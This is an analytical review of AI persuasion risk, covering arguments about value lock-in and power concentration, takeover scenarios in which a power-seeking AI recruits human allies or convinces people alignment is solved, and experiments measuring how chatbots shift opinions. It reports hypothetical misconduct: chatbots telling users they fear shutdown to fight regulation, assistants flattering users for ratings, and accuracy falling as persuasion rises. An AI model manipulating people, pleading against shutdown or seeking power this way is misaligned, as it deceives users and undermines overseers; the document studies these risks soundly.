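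- Random values would lose. Anyone trying to make people care about paperclips would be at a great disadvantage against someone promoting ordinary human values.
- What matters is how good people or AI systems are at persuasion relative to other skills that shape the future. Education also makes people better at arguing, and few people regard it as a threat.
- Changes in values may be irreversible, because people who have adopted new values have no reason to want the old ones back.

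This is a strong reply to the most extreme version of Wei Dai's fear. A tool that made every conclusion equally easy to spread would have to overcome people's existing preferences, while rivals used similar tools to promote conclusions that start with an advantage. The reply is less reassuring about bad values that people find attractive, such as hatred of a neighboring group, because a tool promoting them wouldn't have to start from nothing, as it would with a desire to make paperclips.

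Kokotajlo accepted the point about paperclips and agreed that the issue was broader than AI. But he doubted that the most attractive values would already be common, because ideas need time to adapt to new conditions, just as species do. If technology changes faster than ideas can adapt, the most attractive ones may not have appeared yet. He also saw no reason to expect attractive values to be good ones, even without new technology. Beliefs are somewhat safer than values because reality can prove them wrong, but plenty of false beliefs are attractive.

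He thought education had not made people much more rational as a group in recent decades, and that the internet had probably had a larger effect. He thought persuasion deserved special attention because the tools were already arriving, made ideologies harder to abandon, and favored whoever controlled the technology platforms.

The same commenter asked how much people should worry about a change in values compared with extinction. Suppose a future with values people would endorse on reflection is worth 1, one with drifted values is worth *d*, and extinction is worth 0. Preventing the drift gains 1 − *d*, and preventing extinction after the drift gains *d*. Someone who thinks these matter equally must value the drifted future at half of the good one. Someone who thinks preventing drift matters ten times as much must value it at only an eleventh, which the commenter found very hard to justify.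 But even if the drifted future is worth half of the good one, a permanent drift would be a very large loss.

### Barnes's case and her doubts

The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes developed the argument further in *Risks from AI persuasion*, drawing heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, who also studies the long-run effects of AI. She began with reasons to doubt it. Like Mercier, she thought evolution had probably left few easy ways to manipulate people. She also noted that only about 5 percent of Americans switched party leaning between 2011 and 2017. In the propaganda studies she looked at, the effect was typically only one or two percentage points of the vote.

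But those studies mostly measured brief contact. Barnes argued that persuasion is limited by how much time a persuader can spend with each person, and that friends and partners probably influence people much more than advertisements do. An AI system can spend hours a day with each of millions of people, so it could have a large effect without being more persuasive than a talented human.

She described three worrying systems, each of which would work on about half of its users. For each, she estimated the chance that, with about $100 million of effort beyond ordinary progress in the field, it would be technically possible at least a year before AI systems could make long-range strategic plans.

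| System | What it would achieve | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | People know it may lie and show them fake evidence, but after talking with it they trust it above other sources for days | 15% |
| Companion | After some months, users have an emotional bond with it, and it influences their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | It is so reliable on everyday matters that users also trust it on questions they cannot check, and let it filter their news | 30% |

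Barnes called these "very made-up numbers" and expected to change them a lot after more thought. The one-year gap matters because an AI capable of long-range planning might seek power for itself, and persuasion would then be just one of its methods. She thought such a gap was plausible because a conversation lasts minutes or hours and needs little planning. Training data would also be cheap. At $20 an hour, $100 million pays for 5 million hours, or 30 million ten-minute conversations. That is more than 500 times as many conversations as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model.

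The highly competent persuader would not need to change anyone permanently in one sitting if people trusted it more than other sources and came back before the effect wore off.

Harm could also arise without anybody choosing a conclusion. An assistant trained on customer ratings may learn to tell customers what they want to hear. In the scenario Barnes considered most likely, assistants learn to give strong arguments for the user's current position and weak versions of the other side's, because those answers get the best ratings. Neither the assistant nor the company is trying to promote a particular view, so the assistant is not a persuasion tool, and the scenario is further from a takeover by an AI with goals than anything in Kokotajlo's post.

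In her account of value lock-in, Barnes observed that many people want to preserve their ideology and pass it on. They usually do so imperfectly, because children rebel, converts lose interest, and each retelling changes the message a little. Persuasive AI could remove many of these obstacles, so the ideologies whose followers spread them most aggressively would gain ground more reliably, whether or not they were true. Parents who feared that a rival's AI would manipulate their children might let them use only systems that shared the family's views. In the worst case, she expected isolated groups that could no longer cooperate, or authoritarian states that never fell.

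Parents already have some motive for this. In 2016, about a quarter of people in the UK and 40 percent in the US said they would be unhappy or upset if their child married someone from the opposing party. But disapproving of a marriage is less extreme than controlling everything a child hears, and in her most likely scenario, AI tutors are not much better at indoctrination than existing schools.

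Barnes was unsure whether to regard persuasion as a separate threat, an example of how hard it is to align AI, or one of many ways the world might change. She estimated that the part of the problem distinct from alignment was perhaps ten times smaller than standard alignment failure. But she also thought it might be reasonable to say that a quarter of scenarios resembling alignment failure would involve large-scale persuasion. These estimates are compatible because the second includes any case where an AI seeks power and manipulates the public along the way, while the first includes such a case only if the manipulation would have been a serious danger by itself.

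She also thought her own analysis focused too much on whether persuasive AI would arrive before power-seeking AI. The larger danger might come after developers had solved alignment in a narrow sense. An AI that did exactly what its user wanted could help him avoid ever changing his mind, if he wanted that.

A commenter on Barnes's post thought she paid too much attention to charming chatbots and described a plainer scenario, in which AI makes propaganda twice as effective and censorship a hundred times cheaper, because one censor with AI assistants can do the work of a hundred. Someone who watches five hours of biased content a week might then move 20 points along the ideological spectrum instead of 10. The commenter had no data for these figures and wanted researchers to track the cost of censorship and the effectiveness of propaganda over time. The scenario doesn't depend on anyone becoming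 attached to a chatbot, so evidence that people resist AI companions would not rule it out.

Barnes thought persuasion tools probably had a point of no return too. Once persuasive systems are widespread, the people who control them could also influence any effort to certify which AI systems are truthful. But if people adopted trustworthy assistants and filters first, these could protect them from persuasive systems that came later. Which technology is adopted first might therefore matter more than how good either eventually becomes.

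### Who would gain power

Persuasion tools might mainly give some people power over others. Kokotajlo expected the winners to be large movements, governments and the owners of technology platforms. He also thought democracies might be at a major disadvantage against totalitarian states, partly because tools for dividing a population would improve alongside tools for persuading it. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a pessimistic scenario in which AI companies use their own products politically. When a government threatens to regulate companion chatbots, the companies have the chatbots tell users how afraid they are of being modified or shut down.

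The tools could also spread power more widely. Barnes pointed out that American universities, newspapers and technology companies mostly employ people to the left of the average citizen, so movements with other views have fewer skilled writers to make their case. AI could fill that gap, so that a movement would no longer need hundreds of talented people who agreed with it.

Lower prices alone do not show which effect is stronger. Suppose 44 percent of voters support a measure that needs 51 percent, and a company would gain $30 million if it passed. If moving opinion by one percentage point costs $10 million, the company would have to spend $70 million and won't try. At $1 million a point, it would spend $7 million and make a large profit. What happens next depends on the opposition:

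- A rival company that would lose $30 million can buy the same tool. The two campaigns may cancel out, after the public has heard a great deal of advocacy from both.
- If the losers are 10 million residents who would lose $5 each, they have more at stake in total, $50 million, but none of them has any reason to spend $1 million alone. The company is likely to win unless they organize.
- If the price falls to $1,000 a point, a small residents' association can afford to answer the company, and part of the company's advantage disappears.

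Cheaper persuasion therefore helps those with concentrated interests first, and might help everyone else later if the price keeps falling and they get the same quality. The supplier has an advantage in all three cases. It can sell to both sides, and it could decide a close vote by giving one side a slightly weaker model without either customer noticing. The number of independent suppliers matters because customers could compare results between competitors and switch.

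### Arguments in which the AI has goals

Later writers have argued that AI could gain influence through persuasion, without suddenly seizing power. Their arguments often resemble Kokotajlo's, but the AI in them has its own values or ambitions, so they do not show that harm is possible without agency.

*Partial value takeover without world takeover* considers an AI that is cleverer than most people but not clever enough to take over the world. The AI has an unusual value, such as wanting red vertical stripes near the letter X. It would probably do better to promote this value openly than to hide it and wait for a chance to seize control. For example, it might design a flag with an X and red stripes and say that it stood for something popular. A 1 percent share of influence over the world might be worth about 1 percent of the future, so the AI would not need to risk everything to gain complete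 control.

The flag example partly answers the claim that random values would lose. An unpopular value can spread by being attached to a popular one, as long as people don't have to give up much for it, and they give up almost nothing for red stripes. A commenter noted that this would change if the AI wanted people to spend all their time making stripes, and such a demand would also be much harder to attach to something people like.

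People would have a better chance of noticing AI systems that behaved this way than ones that hid their aims. But attempts to change human values could also begin earlier, before anyone was seriously worried about a takeover. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* leaves open whether this would be bad. If people go on communicating happily with symbols that also please an AI, both might be better off.

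In *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, the AI seeks power and gets it through human allies. It backs several ambitious people at once and gives more help to those who make progress. It does not need the ability to convince every person of every claim. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon are precedents, since they gained enormous power with only human abilities. The leaders of AI companies would be especially valuable allies, because their products already reach hundreds of millions of people and write much of the world's software.

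The precedents are weaker evidence than they look, because most people who sought such power failed, and the few who gained it also relied on war, economic crisis and armed force. The post partly concedes this and replies that an AI could keep trying for years until a crisis gave it an opportunity. It also cites people who developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots as proof that AI can already "hack" humans. But a takeover through allies would require getting chosen people to carry out a particular plan, which is much harder than pushing a vulnerable person into some delusion.

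Commenters raised further objections. One expected AI to surpass people in mathematics long before persuasion, because evolution has shaped human minds far more for persuasion than for mathematics. Another asked what an AI would do with its power if it still needed people to run the economy, and how the result would differ from a chief executive imposing his own values. A third replied that the AI would persuade everyone that alignment was solved, speed up robot production, and take over once it no longer needed people.

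One commenter described a version that needs much less agency. A likable chatbot, not necessarily a clever one, gains the loyalty of several talented people who would never otherwise have worked together. They trust each other because they all trust the chatbot, and they begin to act on its behalf, perhaps without being asked. They might help it win over a politician or discredit its critics. The chatbot serves as a rallying point, as many human leaders do, while its followers supply the ambition and the plans. This comes close to Kokotajlo's self-use scenario, except that the people are attached to the chatbot itself rather than to a belief it helped them strengthen.

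## Experiments on how far one conversation changes an opinion

The arguments about takeover-like harm depend on guesses about how persuasive the tools are, such as Kokotajlo's 10 percent advantage and Barnes's companion that persuades half its users. Researchers have since measured how far one text conversation shifts opinions, in experiments with tens of thousands of people. On average, the AI persuaders in the largest study moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. The strongest ones move it by roughly 13 to 16 points, more than any group of people has managed in direct comparisons. Most of the change disappears within months.

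The largest study, by Hackenburg and colleagues, examined the "levers" of persuasion and is the source of the earlier examples of persuasive prompts and reward models. It ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 707 political issues. It involved 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Several of the same researchers then tested AI against skilled human persuaders in a second project, the expert study.

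### Conversation compared with a written message

In the levers study, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. A message written by the language model GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more than the message did. With the larger model GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more.

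The 200-word message changed opinions about two thirds as much as the conversation did. The conversation's larger effect fits Mercier's view that arguments work best when people can answer each other. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200 words, so the difference may come partly from the extra material. A campaign can show a short message to many people who would never spend nine minutes debating with a chatbot, so the message could have the larger total effect.

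### Larger models and further training

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the amount of computation used in its initial training. The largest model used more than 10,000 times as much as the smallest. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points in persuasion (95 percent interval 1.1 to 2.1). The pattern also held among open models to which the researchers had given the same conversational training.

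Size predicted persuasiveness much less well among models that companies had post-trained in undisclosed ways. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 pp, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, although the researchers believed both were considerably larger. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version was also 3.5 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The researchers assumed the two versions were the same size and differed only in post-training. At 1.6 pp for each tenfold increase in computation, a developer would need about 160 times as much to get the same gain from size alone.

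A routine update can make a popular chatbot much more persuasive when someone asks it to persuade, even if the developer didn't intend it. Outsiders would notice only if they tested each new version.

The researchers also tried to make the models more persuasive. Training open models to imitate successful conversations added only 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using a reward model to choose among candidate replies added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. In the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, this second method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model it was used on, from about 6 to 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

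The same method helped the companies' own models much less, adding 0.6 pp to a baseline of 9.8, even though the reward model chose among 20 candidates in the last experiment and 12 in the one before. The researchers suggested that these models write very similar replies each time, so the reward model has little to choose between. All the candidates also came from the same prompt. Choosing among replies written with different strategies might work better, but nobody tried it.

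These results are relevant to Kokotajlo's point about unequal access. A small group can train a free model to persuade about as well as a leading company's model from the year before, but only if it can get the recorded conversations needed to train a reward model. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body behind much of this research, withholds most transcripts from the expert study, partly because someone could use them to train persuasion models.

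### Facts and evidence worked best

The levers study tested eight prompts, and the most persuasive told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It beat the simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible by 2.3 percentage points, and the next best prompt beat that instruction by 1.4 points. Other prompts told the model to stress that similar people already agree, to use techniques from debates in the UK Parliament, or to choose freely from all the strategies. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the simple instruction.

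Deep canvassing has worked well for human canvassers in field experiments, so Hackenburg and colleagues concluded only that these strategies are weaker when current language models use them. People may value sympathetic questions less when they think a machine is asking.

The researchers used GPT-4o to measure claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, across about 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their counts agreed closely with GPT-4o's. Prompts that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, by 0.30 percentage points for each extra claim (interval 0.23 to 0.38). When prompted for facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

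Claim density accounted for 44 percent of the differences in persuasion across all conditions in the study, and for 75 percent among the companies' own models. This does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers assigned prompts at random, but a prompt that asks for facts also changes a model's tone, the length of its replies and how it answers objections, and any of these could have made it more persuasive.

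### Accuracy fell as persuasion rose

Most of the models' claims were accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 466,769 claims for accuracy from 0 to 100, and 81 percent scored above 50. Its ratings agreed well with those of human fact-checkers.

However, most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
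|---|---|---|
| Asking GPT-4o (March 2025) for facts and evidence | More persuasive | 78% to 62% |
| Asking GPT-4.5 for facts and evidence | More persuasive | 70% to 56% in one experiment, 82% to 72% in another |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, not the August 2024 one | +3.5 pp | Down 12.5 points |
| Adding a reward model to open models | +2.3 pp | Down 2.2 points |
| Training open models on persuasive conversations | No clear effect | Up 4.9 points |

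The first two rows show that asking a model for evidence doesn't guarantee that the evidence will be sound. A model that has to supply 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of well-supported ones and add doubtful ones. Newer models weren't reliably more accurate. In one experiment, GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, which was released more than two years earlier.

The evidence suggests that people don't find false claims more convincing than true ones. When the researchers told the largest open model to make things up, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but persuasion did not increase. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict extra persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of saying more, so developers might be able to make a model more accurate without making it less persuasive.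 Such a model would still filter what it tells people, which the accuracy ratings do not measure.

### The most persuasive combination

To estimate how persuasive an AI could be if someone used every method at once, Hackenburg and colleagues had to avoid a common error. If researchers try hundreds of combinations and report the best result, that result is probably partly luck. They worked around this in three steps:

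1. They trained a statistical model on part of the data to predict how persuasive each combination of language model, prompt, post-training and personalization would be.
2. They used it to pick the 500 most promising conversations from data it had not seen.
3. They measured how far opinion actually moved in those 500.

The best combinations of methods had an average effect of 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. Among people who disagreed at the start, the effect was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The figures for the best combinations reflect the methods available in early 2025, so they are not an upper limit on what AI can do.

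The most persuasive conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, compared with 5.6 overall. If each extra claim adds 0.30 percentage points, the 16.9 extra claims account for about 5 of the 6.5 points of difference. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from comparing prompts and may not hold for such large numbers of claims. The interval around the rate alone gives a range of 3.9 to 6.4 points, so the extra claims could still explain most of the difference.

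The fact-checking model rated 30 percent of the claims in these conversations inaccurate, compared with 16 percent overall. The number of inaccurate claims differed much more, from about one in a typical conversation to about seven in one of the most persuasive, which also contained around sixteen accurate claims.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) predicted that AI could out-persuade even elite human persuaders, because claim density is important to persuasion and a model can produce a great deal of information almost instantly. They tested this in three experiments on political opinions and a fourth on charitable donations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

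Participants rated one of ten UK policy proposals. Software then randomly matched each participant with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all prompted to use facts and evidence. Half of the conversations lasted at least 14 minutes.

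The researchers tried to give people a good chance of winning. They held a tournament in which 1,154 members of the public competed over four rounds, and invited the top tenth or so to face the AI. They also recruited debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten issues themselves. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, and half of them had held about 10,000 or more canvassing conversations.

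| Persuaders | Number | Preparation and pay | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Three hours of practice; prizes of up to £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week ahead; £140 an hour and the same prizes | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
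| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research; same prizes and a bonus for each conversation | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The last row compares the debaters only with the AI persuaders in the same experiment, which did slightly better than the AI persuaders across all three experiments combined. On this stricter comparison, the AI persuaders led the debaters by 6.0 percentage points before the debaters received coaching.

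The coaching tool let the debaters talk with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19 percent longer and contained 54 percent more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

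No individual human was more persuasive than the AI. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 percentage points, for a coached debater, while the AI averaged 13.9 in the first two experiments. The AI was also more persuasive than humans on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners that the researchers examined, which were defined by traits such as age or politics.

Of the participants who opposed a proposal at first, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a person, depending on the group of persuaders. Some of them would probably have switched anyway, so the gap of about 16 percentage points between AI and human persuaders is more informative than either rate alone.

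### Why AI had the advantage

A debater typically took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, the researchers added a condition in which it had to write about as much as the debaters and wait about as long before replying.

Controlling the delay was easy, but the models only loosely followed instructions about length. The researchers therefore changed the instruction every day to correct for earlier messages. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the data already collected, the next day's target is

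(*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose the goal is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 halfway through. The next day's target is then (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words. The final average with this method was 55.

Under these limits, the AI no longer had a lead over the coached debaters (the difference was 0.0 pp, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Its effect was 4.2 pp smaller than the unrestricted AI's. People stayed for just as many exchanges, so boredom does not explain the drop. They rated the restricted AI much lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell only about half as much, and people found the restricted AI more human.

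The limits also cut the number of factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted almost 90 percent of the differences in persuasion. But the details don't fit a simple rule:

- Losing 25 claims cost the AI 4.2 pp, or about 0.17 pp per claim. That is little more than half the rate in the levers study, so each claim may add less once there are already many.
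- The figures for coaching imply that the debaters went from about three claims per conversation to fewer than five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many as that and was no more persuasive.

The second point suggests that skilled people persuade more with each claim, or do something else that the count misses. When the analysis included the restricted AI, people were about 1.4 percentage points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though this difference could be due to chance. Claim density is therefore a good explanation of why unrestricted AI outperforms people, but it doesn't capture everything that makes a persuader effective.

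It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also treat the number of arguments as evidence that the case is strong. This would be the mistake of Yudkowsky's listener, who adds up the signs that the clever arguer chose to mention.

Listeners were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. These results would worry someone who relies on people's natural caution, though they concern individual claims and not whether the conclusion was right.

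In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it reached general intelligence (Krywko, 2025, *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*). The expert study shows that the first part of this forecast has come true in a narrow sense. In text conversations between strangers, AI was more persuasive than everyone the researchers tested, including world champion debaters. But "superhuman" also suggests that people can't resist or match the AI, and some did. About half of its opponents still disagreed afterwards, and it only tied with the debaters when it had to write at their speed.

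That dependence on speed makes the result hard to extend to spoken conversation. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, and people speak several times faster, so they might close part of the gap by talking. Speaking would also slow the model, which could not say 294 words in a second.

### Persuasion on questions with a right answer

Political proposals rarely have an answer that researchers can mark as correct. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared persuasion toward right and wrong answers using a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Participants earned money for correct answers. As they answered, a persuader tried to steer them toward an answer the researchers had assigned at random, which was right about half the time. The persuader was either the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet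 or a person paid for succeeding.

| | With Claude | With a human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Followed advice toward the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Followed advice toward the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Followed advice overall | 67.5% | 59.9% |

These percentages include cases where people would have chosen the recommended answer anyway. Someone who ignored the persuader would still choose that answer about half the time, however good they were at the quiz. Claude's rate was therefore about 17 points higher than expected without persuasion, and the human persuaders' rate was about 10 points higher. These figures cannot be compared with the opinion shifts on a 0 to 100 scale.

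People followed good advice far more often than bad, as Mercier would expect, and most of the time they avoided the wrong answer. But Claude's advantage was 10.3 points when it was misleading them, compared with 3.5 when its advice was good. One reason is that people already followed almost all of the good advice, which left little room for improvement.

This comparison also gives a rough value for the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, if following the advice counts as being convinced. The ratio is 85.1/35.4, or about 2.4, for the human persuaders and 88.6/45.7, or about 1.9, for Claude. A convincing case was weaker evidence when it came from the better persuader, as the theory predicts. The ratio fell much less than in the invented example, where it went from 3 to 1.1, but it would probably be lower on questions people know less about.

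Liu and colleagues also found that Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. They attributed this to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. It was misleading them about half of the time. A tool like the trusted assistant Barnes imagined, which is right on most questions and misleads people on only a few, would be much harder to catch.

The two projects offer different explanations for why AI is more persuasive than people. Liu and colleagues thought AI might express more conviction. In the expert study, AI used fewer strengthening words than the human persuaders, and controlling for such wording did not reduce its advantage. The models and tasks differed, so each explanation could be right where it was tested. A confident tone may help more when the listener has to pick one of two answers, while making many claims may help more when she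 is weighing a policy.

### How long the change lasts

When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month after the first levers experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained. People had two separate conversations in that experiment, and the range covers both.

The expert study waited much longer. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues got new ratings from 2,782 of the roughly 4,000 people who had discussed a political issue, five to ten months after the conversation:

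| | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later | 95 percent interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuaders | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 |

In a follow-up survey months later, about a seventh of AI's effect remained. The human persuaders' effect was no longer measurable, and AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 percentage points. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't. The researchers checked in several ways whether such differences explained the result and still found an advantage for AI.

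Together, the two follow-ups suggest that most of the loss comes early and the rest comes slowly. If an effect lost the same proportion every month and 42 percent was left after the first, about 1 percent would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. The expert study found that considerably more remained. The comparison is loose, since the two projects used different models and issues.

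Participants might change their answers after a conversation only because they guess what the researchers hope to see. That is a less likely explanation for the small part of the change that remains many months later, when participants have probably forgotten most of what the chatbot told them.

For the arguments about lasting harm, 1.9 pp is a better starting point than 12.9 pp, because Kokotajlo's scenario requires an advantage that persists, and a single conversation gives a small one. If people talk to a persuasion tool every week, each conversation could renew the effect before it fades, or people could tire of the tool and stop listening. The decline in the quiz suggests that people would stop listening, but those conversations took place in one session with a partner that was often wrong. None of these studies tested months of repeated conversation on the same issue, which Barnes thought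 would matter most.

### From paid participants to the public

Using paid participants matters less for comparing persuaders than for measuring the size of their effects. If paid participants are unusually attentive, that should help both human debaters and chatbots, but it could make them look more effective than they would be with someone reading messages on a bus.

Human persuaders might also do better under other conditions. The software in the expert study did not let them paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. These limits kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but they also slowed people down in a contest where speed was decisive. More importantly, the persuaders were strangers to their listeners. A friend or a family doctor starts with trust that a stranger has to earn, and none of the experiments shows that AI can out-persuade someone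 the listener already knows.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied support for candidates rather than agreement with proposals, and found that conversations with AI could shift voters' preferences too. But telling a researcher which candidate you prefer is different from voting. Donations are a stricter test because they cost the listener money, and the expert study's fourth experiment covered them.

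The experiments differ most from ordinary life in that the researchers could be sure of an audience. A campaign cannot, and its effect on public opinion depends on both how many people it reaches and how much it moves each of them. Suppose a chatbot persuades 2 percent of voters to have a long conversation and leaves a lasting effect of 1.9 pp on each. Average opinion among all voters then moves by about 0.04 pp. An advertisement with a lasting effect of 0.1 pp would move the average twice as far if it reached 80 percent of voters. To have a larger effect than the advertisement, the chatbot would have to be part of something that people already use every day.

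## Experiments on tailoring arguments to the listener

Experiments so far give limited support to the assumption, common in warnings about AI persuasion, that the danger comes from tailoring arguments to the listener. In the largest test, information about the listener added about 0.4 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points. But the worry is greatest for chatbots that people use every day, and these could learn far more about their users than the persuaders in the experiments knew about their listeners.

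A persuader can fit its arguments to the listener in three ways:

- In group tailoring, it writes for a category of people, such as Democrats or pensioners, and everyone in the category gets the same message.
- In personalization, it receives information about one listener, such as her age, her party or her reasons for holding a view.
- In adaptation, it responds to what the listener says during the conversation, and needs no data about her beforehand.

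Group tailoring and personalization are also called microtargeting. Adaptation happens in any conversation with a chatbot. If a resident writes that she is worried about deliveries to her shop, the chatbot will talk about deliveries, whether or not it already had data showing that she owns a shop. An experiment that compares a chatbot with and without personal data therefore measures only the effect the data have beyond that of adaptation.

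A chatbot can also collect the data itself. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on AI persuasion, Jones and Bergen (2024) point out that a language model can ask questions, store the answers, and hold back an argument until it has enough information to present it well.

It is unclear how much adapting an argument to the listener adds to its persuasiveness. Conversations persuaded more than written messages in the levers study, but this may be partly because they contained more material. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes two online experiments in which the political scientist Lisa Argyle and her colleagues compared tailored messages and interactive chats with one well-written generic argument. Neither was clearly more persuasive than the generic argument. Moral reframing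 and deep canvassing, which both depend heavily on the individual listener, also did poorly in the levers study.

### When tailoring can help

Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different arguments. Let *e*(*m*, *x*) be the number of points by which message *m* moves listener *x*. A persuader who knows all these values gains

mean over *x* of [max over *m* of *e*(*m*, *x*)] − max over *m* of [mean over *x* of *e*(*m*, *x*)]

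by giving each person the best message for her, compared with giving everyone the message that works best on average. If the same message is best for everybody, the gain is zero.

Suppose the campaign to close the main street has two arguments, and a fifth of the residents are shopkeepers. The numbers are invented:

| | Shopkeepers (20%) | Other residents (80%) | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
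| Argument about trade | 8 pp | 2 pp | 3.2 pp |
| Argument about safety | 5 pp | 6 pp | 5.8 pp |
| Best argument for each group | 8 pp | 6 pp | 6.4 pp |

Perfect tailoring adds 0.6 points. But if the tool misclassifies a quarter of each group, the average effect falls to about 5.5 points, which is less than the campaign would have achieved by giving everyone the argument about safety.

Political messages may rarely have very different effects on different groups. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite studies in which political messages affected people with different demographic traits in broadly similar ways.

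### Debates against GPT-4 with personal data

The most often cited evidence that personalization makes arguments more persuasive comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 people in the United States for ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They randomly assigned each participant a side to defend and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another person.

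In half the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4's prompt included the instruction to "astutely use this information". Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

The researchers compared the odds that a participant would end with higher agreement with the opponent's side:

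| Comparison | Difference in odds | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with data, against person without data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without data, against person without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with data, against person without data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 with data, against GPT-4 without data | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% |

The 81.2 percent is an increase in odds, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81 percent more people. If half of the participants would end above some point on the scale after debating a person, about 64 percent would after debating GPT-4 when it had the data.

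It is also not the gain from personalization, because the two opponents differ both in whether they have the data and in whether they are a machine or a person. Only the last row isolates the effect of the data, and its interval includes zero. The original article reported that difference as statistically significant (*P* = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* that attributed this to a calculation error and gave the correct value as 0.07. They now say that the comparison cannot establish an advantage for personalization, probably because the groups were too small.

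The mistaken reading persists in later work. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes the 81.2 percent figure as a comparison with "a persuader operating without personalization data" and refers to a consensus that personalization is decisive. Its own experiment personalized the text in every AI condition, so it could not test that claim.

The result is inconclusive, so personalization may still have an effect, and a 48.7 percent gain would be large if it were real. The debate format may also have given the personal data more influence than they would have in other settings. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for the long lists of facts that made other chatbots persuasive. The choice of points matters more when a persuader can make only a few. The researchers found no difference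 in writing style between GPT-4 with and without the data, and they suspected that the data changed which issues it raised.

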